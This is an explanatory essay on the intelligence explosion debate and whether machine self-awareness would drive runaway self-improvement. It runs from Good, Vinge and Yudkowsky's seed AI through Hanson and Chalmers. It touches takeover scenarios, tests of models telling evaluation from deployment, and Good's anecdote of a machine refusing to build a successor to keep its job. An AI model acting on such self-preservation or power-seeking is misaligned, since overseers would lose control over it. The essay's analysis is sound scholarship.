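# Would a self-aware machine quickly become superintelligent? The evidence and the intelligence explosion debate

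## The claim and what it would take to test it

A common prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) in films and journalism is that a self-aware machine would soon become superintelligent, far surpassing the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. On this view, a machine that becomes aware of itself will redesign itself, and each new version will do the same. The prediction overlaps with an older and more careful proposal, the intelligence explosion hypothesis, which says that machines good enough at designing machines would set off runaway growth in machine intelligence, with each generation designing a better one. People often treat the two as a single idea, but the intelligence explosion would start with skill at design, whether or not the machine had any notion of itself.

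*Machine Self-awareness*, by the journalist Larry Greenemeier in the June 2010 Scientific American, states the popular version compactly. Greenemeier wrote that a machine which knows that it exists and how it is built could work out a better version of itself, and that later generations, each perhaps only hours long, would bring further improvements. This was the view of Will Wright, the designer of the Sims games, who expected self-improvement to follow when self-awareness first occurs, and then better machines "made without humans involved".

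Others in the same article had different views. Hod Lipson, a roboticist then at Cornell University, said that the less engineers can foresee, the more their machines must adapt and decide for themselves. He thought machines move toward consciousness and self-awareness as they get better at learning how to learn, which reverses Wright's order. The logician Selmer Bringsjord said that people repeatedly "bootstrap" themselves past their mental limits, which animals apparently cannot do. This comparison makes Wright's picture attractive, but Bringsjord doubted that a properly programmed machine would acquire any supernatural power. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected machines to follow a path like that of human evolution, with no sudden invasion, though he thought they would end up beyond human control or understanding.

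The article belonged to a Scientific American feature, *12 Events That Will Change Everything*, in which the editors rated how likely each event was by 2050. They rated machine self-awareness "likely". In *Yawn, World Remade*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that such a consequential forecast deserved far more than a 700-word comment. He restated the rating as a better-than-even chance of "advanced AI", without remarking that he had moved from awareness to ability.

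### Older statements of the idea

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good did not mention awareness in this argument. He did wonder whether a machine could feel pain, but he listed that among the ethical problems and gave it no role in the explosion.

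Something like a self does enter Good's discussion a few lines later, as something that could slow progress. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. The reply was that even an egotistical machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Still, a machine with a stake in its own survival might well be slower to build a successor, a possibility the popular claim leaves out.

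Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closer to Wright's version a year after Good. In the excerpt published in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, Minsky held that a program could not improve itself substantially without at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving. "Given a model of its own workings", it could apply its problem-solving power to improving itself, and a rapid evolution would begin once programs had a genuine capacity for this. The magazine's editors cut the next sentence, which Yampolskiy (2015) quotes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. It says that as the machine improves both itself and its model of itself, people will begin to see the phenomena they associate with words like "consciousness" and "intuition". Minsky thus distinguished the working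 model of itself that a program needs near the start from the signs of consciousness that appear later as a result of its improvement.

The imagery of waking up owes a good deal to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. *Technological Singularity* (1993) listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence, including computers that are "awake" and large networks that "wake up". Vinge wrote that the event might surprise even the researchers, and asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". His only answer was an analogy to the rise of humankind. The original conference text, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), also mentioned a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours, the same pace that Wright gave seventeen years later.

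Without its imagery, Vinge's argument is close to Good's. He argues that progress speeds up when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that this progress includes creating still more intelligent entities. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, and a machine could run those trials faster still. The argument doesn't require the machine to be awake. Vinge assumed that waking and superhuman intelligence would arrive together, so the essay gives no reason to think that one would cause the other.

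### What "self-awareness" can mean

The popular claim sounds plausible partly because "self-aware" has at least four meanings in common use. These meanings have very different implications for whether a machine could redesign itself.

A system is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Most people probably picture this when they imagine a machine waking up. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for judging whether AI systems are conscious, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from a system's ability to model itself as an object distinct from the world. A machine could have that ability, and the framework leaves open whether it would also feel anything. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, thought engineers could ignore the feeling. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy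 (1995) took a program's consciousness of self to consist in having certain facts about its own mental processes. He concluded that robots would not need qualia, the felt qualities of experience, to show any behaviour that humans show.

A self-model is a system's representation of its own body, abilities, knowledge or design that it can use in reasoning or planning. It can be quite simple. Lipson told Scientific American about a robot that learned to move again after researchers removed one of its legs, as its image of its own body changed. Minsky's "model of its own workings" is a much more ambitious self-model.

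Introspection is access to one's own internal states that does not come only from outside observation or training text. Training text matters here because language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn partly from writing about language models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself a "transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design) because its developers trained it to, without ever inspecting its own architecture. Under the paper's standard, a self-description counts as introspection only if it is accurate, the model could not infer it from its own earlier outputs, and the model registered the fact internally before or while reporting it.

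Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, such as that it is a language model being tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple check, which is to tell the system to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that answers in German has shown that it can apply a fact about itself. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides the ability into five levels, from lowest to highest: recognising oneself as an AI, telling a test from real use, knowing how one's training worked, reasoning about what one's outputs will mean for one's own future, and predicting one's own behaviour and the limits of one's reasoning. The top level overlaps with having a self-model, so the borders between these senses are not sharp.

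Which sense of "self-aware" we choose can settle the question before any experiment begins. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, inferred when asked about its situation that it was probably part of a study of AI self-awareness, though nothing in the question indicated this. If Wright's claim requires only that, the condition was met in 2024, and machine generations did not start passing in hours. A defender would fairly reply that a machine can know it is a language model without understanding how it is built. But then the claim is about a machine having a detailed model of its own design, and no longer about its waking up.

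Researchers had seen the need for finer distinctions well before language models. In April 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a two-day workshop on self-aware computer systems. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, separated three things that a machine might do:

- Explicit self-awareness means having a full self-model, covering such matters as the system's history, situation, abilities, goals and knowledge, in a form that its general reasoning can use and communicate.
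- Self-monitoring means checking and adjusting one's internal processes for a purpose. Operating systems and insects do this, and may have no general reasoning at all.
- Self-explanation means recounting and justifying one's actions and inferences, which a system can do without a full self-model.

A laptop that dims its screen when the battery runs low monitors itself without knowing that it is a laptop. Amir and colleagues wrote that being adaptive and robust does not necessarily require explicit self-awareness, though many researchers expected that higher degrees of adaptiveness and robustness would require it.

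They borrowed an example from McCarthy to show what explicit self-awareness might add. When a fish is not swimming, it cannot review its earlier swimming to improve for next time. It also cannot take instruction from a more experienced fish or contemplate designing a fish better suited than itself to certain conditions. A self-aware swimming robot could do all of these.

The example of a fish designing a better fish illustrates the popular claim but only partly supports it. A fish that could contemplate a better design might still fail to find one. The designer also doesn't have to be a fish. Natural selection has produced faster swimmers without any knowledge, and human engineers improve ships' hulls. A designer does need knowledge of the thing it is designing, which for a self-aware machine is itself. The open question is whether being the thing it designs gives the machine any advantage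 over an equally able engineer, human or machine, with the same blueprints.

### Four links

Spelled out, the claim that awareness leads quickly to superintelligence is a chain:

1. Awareness gives a machine usable knowledge of its own design.
2. That knowledge allows the machine to make an improvement.
3. Improvements make further ones easier, or at least no harder.
4. The cycle is fast.

The popular claim needs every link in the chain. The intelligence explosion hypothesis doesn't need the first, that self-awareness gives a machine useful knowledge of its own design, because Good's machine gets its designs from general ability. If that link failed, the popular claim would fail too, but Good's argument would be unaffected. If improvements got steadily harder, that would weaken both.

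One step in the claim is from self-awareness to usable self-knowledge. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, was optimistic about this step because programmers can let a program read every component of its own state, which no human can do with a brain. But McCarthy also thought that neural states are the wrong terms for expressing what a person or robot knows about its situation. A machine that can print out every number inside itself may understand what the numbers do no better than anyone else. The step would be supported if a system could tell engineers something true and useful about its own workings, such as which component causes a certain kind of error, that they could not have got from its documentation or from watching its behaviour. It would count against the step if systems did well on tests of self-awareness but still knew their own design only from what people had written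 about it.

Self-knowledge is not enough for a machine to improve itself. Minsky noted that it must also be able to recognise an improvement when it finds one. This is hard for a general-purpose system because, as Yampolskiy points out, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. Some ways of improving a program also require almost no self-understanding. A computer could in principle search every possible program up to a certain length and keep one that it can prove is better, though the search would take far too long to be practical. A machine that made better changes to itself with a self-model than without one would be good evidence that self-knowledge helps. If blind trial and error did as well with the same computing power, that would count against the claim.

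The claim that improvements do not get harder separates runaway self-improvement from the ordinary kind. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems do the next round of improving. Yampolskiy adds that such a system must get better at getting better, so inventing a faster kind of memory would qualify but buying more memory would not. One test case is a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. It has complete access to its own design and improves itself, perhaps by 20 percent on the first pass and 3 percent on the second. After a few more passes, the gain is zero. If the gains kept shrinking in that proportion, the total would level off at about 24 percent however long the program ran. If each pass instead yielded 20 percent, fifty passes would make the program about 9,000 times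 faster.

The figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the outcome depends on this link. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested that both outcomes are possible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he described a critical level of complexity below which machines build ever poorer machines, and above which the process can become "explosive". David Chalmers's later version of Good's argument also depends on this link. To test it, one would measure the gain from each round against the effort that went into it. Steady or growing gains for the same effort would support the link, and gains that shrink or take more and more effort to obtain would count against it.

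A process can compound and still take decades, as economic growth does. Good gave no timescale for the explosion, Vinge spoke of months or days, and Wright spoke of hours. Vinge expected speed because machines could run through possibilities faster than brains can. That is persuasive for problems that thinking or simulation can solve, but less so where a new design needs a long training run, a physical experiment or a new chip factory. To test the claims about speed, we would need to know how long a complete round takes, from idea to working successor, and which part takes the longest. Rounds that shorten as the machines improve would support Wright's picture, while a slow step that greater intelligence does not shorten would count against it.

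### Why arriving together is not enough

Evidence that self-awareness and ability rise together over successive generations of machines would be the easiest to collect and the easiest to misread. There is already some sign of this pattern. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that scores on a large test of situational awareness correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam used to measure general ability. The review takes the correlation as a reason to ask whether the test measures awareness at all or just general ability, and it does not conclude that awareness makes models capable.

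Even if a perfect test showed that awareness and ability rise together, there would be several possible explanations. Awareness might increase ability, as Wright supposed. Ability might produce awareness, as Lipson supposed, because a model that reasons well can work out what it is from the clues around it. The full title of *The Reasoning Trap* also suggests this, describing logical reasoning as a "pathway" to situational awareness. Or more training and computing power might increase both, much as taller children read better because they are older. The order of events would not settle which explanation is right, since a model might pass an awareness test shortly before a leap in ability merely because the awareness test was easier.

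To settle the question, researchers could take two copies of the same system, give one a self-model, and see which does better. A University of Maryland group did roughly this when it attached a small self-monitoring loop to a learning program. To test the popular claim, researchers would also need to give the system an equally detailed description of some other machine and ask it to improve that one. If it did this as well as it improved itself, the benefit would come from knowing a design, whether or not the design was its own.

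## The debate from 1998 to 2009

In 1998 nobody had a machine they could test this way. Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, was more than a decade old and had almost no successors. People based their arguments about runaway improvement on economic history, evolution, and their own sense of how hard AI would be.

### Hanson's collection of 1998

Vinge used the word "singularity" for the point where greater-than-human intelligence arrives and our models of the future stop working. Conversations about it tended to wander. Hoping for a better critical examination, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks that September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

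The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three separate claims in the word "singularity": Verticality (technical progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates minds beyond the human level) and Unpredictability (we cannot know what comes afterwards). None of the three involves awareness. Vinge seemed to believe all of them, but Bostrom doubted that the last followed from the other two. He thought the builders of a superintelligence could influence its values, and that knowing those values would tell us a good deal about what came next. He also thought it was a mistake to assume that a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and take up some worthier purpose. This contradicts part of the familiar story in which a machine wakes up and acquires aims of its own.

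Hanson's own comment was mostly about speed. He thought some people pictured a single engineer working to make itself 1 percent smarter, and completing any mental task faster as its intelligence grew. If the first improvement takes a year and later ones are no harder, each takes about 1 percent less time than the one before. Even infinitely many improvements would then take only 101 years in total, so intelligence would become infinite by that date. If each improvement instead needs 1 percent more work than the one before, every improvement takes exactly a year, and the engineer gets smarter by a steady 1 percent a year. If each needs 2 percent more work, the improvements take longer and longer, and growth slows down. The explosion therefore depends on the assumption that the task stays equally hard.

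Hanson expected intelligence to get harder to improve, because people usually make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers' productivity improves more slowly over time. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady rate. Computer tools had in effect made engineers much smarter without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

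A defender could object that a student who learns more still has the same brain, whereas the hypothesis is about minds that change their own design. The chip engineers are a better comparison, because their tools helped them make better tools. They came up again on the mailing list when Hanson criticised a calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and the list's most fervent contributor. Yudkowsky had imagined computers of human ability taking over the design of faster computers. The first doubling of their speed would take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so their speed would become infinite after four years.

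Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. He also did not think that having twice as many chip researchers next year would halve it. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next. This loop had produced exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason why automating the engineers' remaining work should make it explosive. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the arithmetic as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought. Bostrom was also cautious about hardware trends, writing in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years or so.

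Max More, a philosopher who had helped start the Extropian movement, asked why a machine with human-level intelligence should be any good at making itself smarter. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not made themselves smarter. A much faster thinker would still have to wait for experiments and for the cooperation of slower people. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The obvious reply is that a cognitive scientist cannot open up a brain and edit it, while a program can at least get at its own code. This is where self-knowledge could matter most to the argument, and Yudkowsky later built his case on it.

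In his replies, Vinge conceded that great speed was "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, which he inferred mostly by analogy with past progress. He also no longer tied awareness to ability. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect, since in people the self-aware part is probably a very small part of the mind. Such a being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, making decisions based on vast amounts of processing it was unaware of. Responding on the mailing list, Sullivan made much the same point about large companies, where an ordinary human chief executive makes decisions based on more work than any human could do. If they were right, ability could increase greatly while awareness stayed roughly where it is now. This was a notable change for Vinge, whose image of computers waking up had done a lot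 to link the two ideas.

His forecast was also less settled than his reputation suggests. On 15 September 1998 he ranked a "very hard takeoff", a sudden jump to superhuman ability, as the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. He suggested that if engineers of very large systems moved from conventional programming to non-deterministic methods more like those of biology, the singularity was probably on its way. The neural networks that took over AI research from about 2012 fit that description fairly well, since engineers train them instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. But this sign only helps predict whether very capable machines will arrive, and is of little use in predicting how fast they would improve after that.

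Hanson ended up frustrated. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis to defend, and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Yudkowsky had more hope of a productive argument. In a message headed *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he listed the matters of fact on which it turned:

- how computing technology would progress
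- what course a self-improving AI would take
- what technology a superhuman mind could develop
- the technology for enhancing human brains
- the cognitive science of what enhancement would do
- how human society would develop meanwhile

He could not think offhand of anything else that depended on knowable facts, and his list did not include whether the machine would be self-aware.

### Spiritual machines

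Consciousness returned to the discussion with Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which predicted that machines would claim to be conscious within a few decades and that people would largely come to believe them. On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, gathered Kurzweil and seven or eight others at Stanford to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Between 700 and 800 people came. According to an attendee's report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), Hofstadter admitted to stacking the panel with people already sympathetic to something like machine sentience, because he wanted them to discuss how such machines would behave and how people should deal with them, not whether AI systems could be conscious.

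Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that household robots would evolve over several decades. The first general-purpose robots, comparable to lizards, would only run application programs, and their successors, comparable to mice, would learn from reward and punishment. Later robots would simulate the world around them, including people's feelings, and could hold a simple conversation about their own feelings. Abstract reasoning would come only in the generation after that. Moravec therefore expected a kind of self-model to arrive before high intelligence. But he expected human engineers and a growing market to produce each generation, and in his account the robots' ability to talk about themselves doesn't speed up their development.

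Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was the pessimist on the panel. He worried most that mindless machines might process vast amounts of information with no values to guide them. He also feared that tiny self-copying devices would spread without people or the devices themselves intending it. Machines could be dangerous in these ways without being self-aware. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, made a related point in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, his answer at the symposium. He said a pocket calculator was already better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, but nobody felt threatened because it was a different kind of intelligence. Kelly expected most of the minds that people build, even the smartest, to be different in this way.

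*Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), edited by Jay Richards for the Discovery Institute, took up the argument over consciousness that Hofstadter had wanted to avoid. It set out Kurzweil's position, four critics' objections and Kurzweil's replies. The best-known critic was the philosopher John Searle, who relied on his Chinese room argument. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers might convince people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle held that a computer running a program doesn't understand its symbols either. He said this was true of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and that making it faster would not change that. Kurzweil replied that the man is only one component, like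 a processor or a neuron, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system.

Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but the answer hardly matters for the intelligence explosion. Deep Blue won whether or not it understood what it was doing, and Searle did not deny that computers would become far more powerful. If a program can play chess without understanding it, a program could presumably also design chips or write better programs without understanding them in Searle's sense. Kurzweil's forecasts rested on the growth of computing power and on copying the workings of the brain. He expected consciousness to come with these, but it had no part in producing the growth. The biologist Michael Denton raised a different objection in the same book, that the parts of an organism depend on one another in a way that a machine's parts do not. If he was right, machines might never match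 a brain, which would be a problem for both Kurzweil and Good.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky had meanwhile helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It planned to build a "seed AI", a program that understands its own code, rewrites it, and uses the gains to rewrite it again. Such a program could begin well below human ability, or as Yudkowsky had put it in his comment for Hanson, "An acorn is not a tree".

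Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, partly answers More's question about why human minds have not improved themselves. People perceive only the highest levels of the mind's organisation. Someone can remember a birthday party but not how the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to form memories, stored it. Evolution built those lower levels without foresight, and could keep a new part only if it was immediately useful. A human designer can plan ahead and change several parts at once so that they work together. Once an AI has any intelligence, however primitive, that intelligence becomes a tool for building more. A seed AI would thus have both a designer's foresight and the access to its own machinery that people lack.

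His reasons for expecting speed were partly physical. Transistors switch far faster than neurons, which he put at about 200 cycles a second, and a program can be given more hardware. To these, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, added the effect of the improved system doing the improving. The book is about how to build an AI that stays benevolent, and it compares a forecaster's idea of caution with an engineer's. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. The same reasoning applied to AI gives two very different sets of assumptions:

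| | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and needs human help or experience of the real world | Rapid and self-directed |
| Ability needed at the start | Near human level | No general intelligence needed |
| Time taken | Months or years to pass the human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| Place in the world | Part of the economy, and has to cooperate with people | Has its own advanced nanotechnology and a drastic advantage in power |

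An engineer can plan for what the right-hand column describes without believing it, but Yudkowsky went further and wrote that he thought an "ultrarapid takeoff" was the most likely scenario. His arguments give reasons to think that an AI could work on itself faster than people could work on it. They are much weaker on how hard the next improvement would be, which Hanson had said the explosion depended on.

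Seed AI gives self-awareness a larger role than any other proposal of the period, but only in the sense of a self-model. The program has to represent its own code well enough to improve it. It doesn't have to feel anything, and the table allows for a system that starts the process without general intelligence. The word "self-aware" appears in *Creating Friendly AI* in a passage about rights. Yudkowsky quotes Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which a digital mind becomes a citizen once it is self-aware, and nobody may then interfere with it without its consent. He added the question "defined how?" in brackets after the phrase.

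The forecasts proved too early. In 1998 Yudkowsky wore T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target, not a prediction. That September he told the mailing list that with computing power equal to one human brain and a project as large as the wartime atomic bomb programme, he could have an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. The institute's later best guess was that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

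The institute produced no such system by any of those dates. The advances of the 2010s came mostly from university groups and large companies training neural networks with a great deal of computing power. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, lists the hope of building a generally intelligent AI before 2010 among the predictions that turned out wrong or overconfident. The list also includes Yudkowsky's confidence that progress would be sudden, confined to one place and possible without much computing power. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That includes *Creating Friendly AI* but not his later arguments for a fast takeoff. The missed dates are a good reason to distrust the timetable, but they are weaker evidence about what a seed AI would do, because nobody had built one.

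### The bootstrap fallacy

Researchers had been trying to build a self-improving AI for fifty years. Alan Turing had proposed a "child machine" that people could teach until it reached adult ability, and self-improvement was later on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name. By the 2000s, the idea that an AI could learn to improve itself indefinitely had a dismissive name, the "bootstrap fallacy". J. Storrs Hall, who worked on both nanotechnology and AI, examined the idea in *Self-improving AI: an Analysis* (2007). He noted that every attempt at an endlessly self-improving program had failed, and contrasted this with the optimists' argument that a successful one would start a feedback loop and a rapid, exponential rise in intelligence.

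Both sides can explain the failures. A critic can take them as evidence that programs run out of improvements they can find. An optimist can say that the programs all started with too little ability, much as a lump of uranium below the critical mass does not sustain a chain reaction. The optimist's case then depends on how much ability is enough. If a self-improver has to start at about the level of a competent AI researcher, at first it only adds one researcher to the thousands already at work. Early improvements would come at roughly the pace of ordinary research, unless the program was cheap to copy or ran much faster than a person.

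If self-improvement requires a high starting level of skill, that also counts against the popular claim that a self-aware machine would quickly become superintelligent, since a program with a beginner's engineering skill could do little even with full access to its own code.

### Two questions in one questionnaire

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the largest professional society for electrical engineers, devoted a special report to the singularity. It asked prominent technologists and scientists whether the singularity would occur and, separately, whether machines would become conscious. Some expected conscious machines but no singularity, a combination that the popular claim rules out.

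Jeff Hawkins, who had created the PalmPilot handheld computer and then started a company to build brain-like software, said that machines designing machines would never lead to a sudden exponential rise in intelligence. Intelligent machines would need training in each field, as people do, and training takes time. Hawkins expected some machines to be self-aware, but self-awareness would not shorten the training.

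The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason at all to believe in a coming singularity, and compared it to the jet packs and underwater cities imagined in his childhood. He thought machines were already conscious in the sense that they made information available to their various parts, but that we would never know whether they had first-person experience. In the first sense, then, machines had become conscious without anything dramatic happening.

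In an article in the same issue, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who thought machines could be conscious in principle, argued that consciousness does not seem to require self-reflection, language or memory. If that is correct, a machine could have experiences and still lack the representation of its own design that it would need to improve itself. The replies were few and came from people who mostly had no evidence about self-improving machines, so they cannot show which view was right. But they show that well-informed people could accept that machines could be aware and reject the intelligence explosion without contradicting themselves.

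### One system or many

Hanson contributed an article on the economics of the singularity to that issue, and his view of how fast growth could become had changed a lot since 1998. He pointed out that the economy had twice begun to double many times faster, first with farming and then with industry. By the twentieth century it was doubling roughly every fifteen years. Hanson estimated that if machine intelligence brought another jump of similar size, the doubling time might fall to between a week and a month. Two or three past events are weak evidence for a forecast. But Hanson had accepted that growth could become extraordinarily fast, and his remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky was about where it would happen.

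They argued about it at length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought a single project might produce an AI that went from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or even hours, leaving the rest of the world behind. He called this going "FOOM". His main argument was that an AI could rewrite the very process that improved it, which had never been possible before. Natural selection shaped brains, but its own method stayed much the same, and human culture improved knowledge but did not redesign the brain. He compared a self-rewriting AI to the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction kept growing once each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission.

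Hanson expected many systems to improve together. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from many small pieces of knowledge and technique, and very little from a few deep insights into how minds should work. No single project could produce all of those pieces. It would do better to buy, copy or trade for them, and its own discoveries would leak out in the same way. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, had similarly argued in Hanson's 1998 collection that a small group would lack the specialists to get far ahead in every field at once. Hanson added that farming and industry had spread widely enough that no small group used either to take over the world.

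Yudkowsky answered the historical comparison by arguing that farmers and manufacturers could not rewrite their own brains, so the past may be a poor guide to a machine that can. He also noted that human brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans can do vastly more, which suggests that a few changes in design can matter a great deal. Hanson could reply that people owe much of that advantage to culture, accumulated by sharing. They disagreed about whether intelligence depends on a few powerful design ideas or on a large stock of shared knowledge, and in 2008 there was no general-purpose AI to study for an answer.

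Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Hanson's required the machine to be conscious. Yudkowsky's AI needed access to its own code and the skill to improve it. Hanson's favoured route to machine intelligence was the emulation, a detailed copy of a particular person's brain running on a computer. An emulation would be about as self-aware as a machine could be, since it would remember a human life and think of itself as that person, but it would know no more about its own neurons than the original did. The rapid growth Hanson expected from emulations did not depend on self-knowledge. They would be cheap to copy and could run fast, so the supply of skilled workers could grow as quickly as factories could make computers.

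### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. It was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the prospect of people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It thought that the public and futurists dwelt too much on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems, but its members agreed that more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile.

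The panel's scepticism deserves weight because its members knew better than almost anyone how often AI programs had made early gains and then stalled. But like Hanson and Yudkowsky, they had no measurements of how the returns to AI research change as machines improve. Their experience was also with systems quite unlike the large neural networks that began to transform the field about three years later. Some members recommended work on a better definition of "intelligence explosion", more than forty years after Good had introduced the phrase.

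## Theoretical arguments: does runaway improvement need self-awareness?

Some members of the AAAI panel had wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied one the next year. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) rewrote Good's argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. None of the premises mentions consciousness. Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness, so he was well placed to notice if runaway improvement needed a conscious machine.

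### Chalmers's premises

By "AI" Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

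Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, both much longer than Wright's few hours. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers bases his case for human-level AI on brains and evolution. If the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster. Searle would object that the resulting machine might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform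 the world, he writes, "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

Chalmers relies on an extendible method to get from AI to AI+. This is a way of building intelligent systems that people can easily improve, so that it produces more intelligent ones. Programming qualifies, since almost every program has had room for improvement, and so does machine learning. Human reproduction does not, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation does not clearly qualify either, because past a certain point a more faithful emulation copies the same mind more accurately without making it more intelligent.

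That is awkward for the popular claim, because emulations would be the most obviously self-aware machines. Chalmers thinks they could still speed up progress, but by working as fast or numerous researchers in search of an extendible method, much as Hanson had imagined.

The step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. If the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its creator, and every system can create a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, then after n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1 and superintelligence is set at 100 times the human level, 49 generations are enough.

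The induction works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If a 10 percent gain led to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 percent above where it started.

Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. His evidence was that a fairly small difference in design ability meant Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that this evidence is much too weak. He points out that the example comes from the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high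 over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still much worse at designing intelligent machines. Both points seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

Chalmers did not claim to have proved that more intelligent systems would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he responded to 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on this thesis, since he suspected that his argument depended largely on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. If we could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, presumably because a teacher who is 10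 percent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. Anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different.

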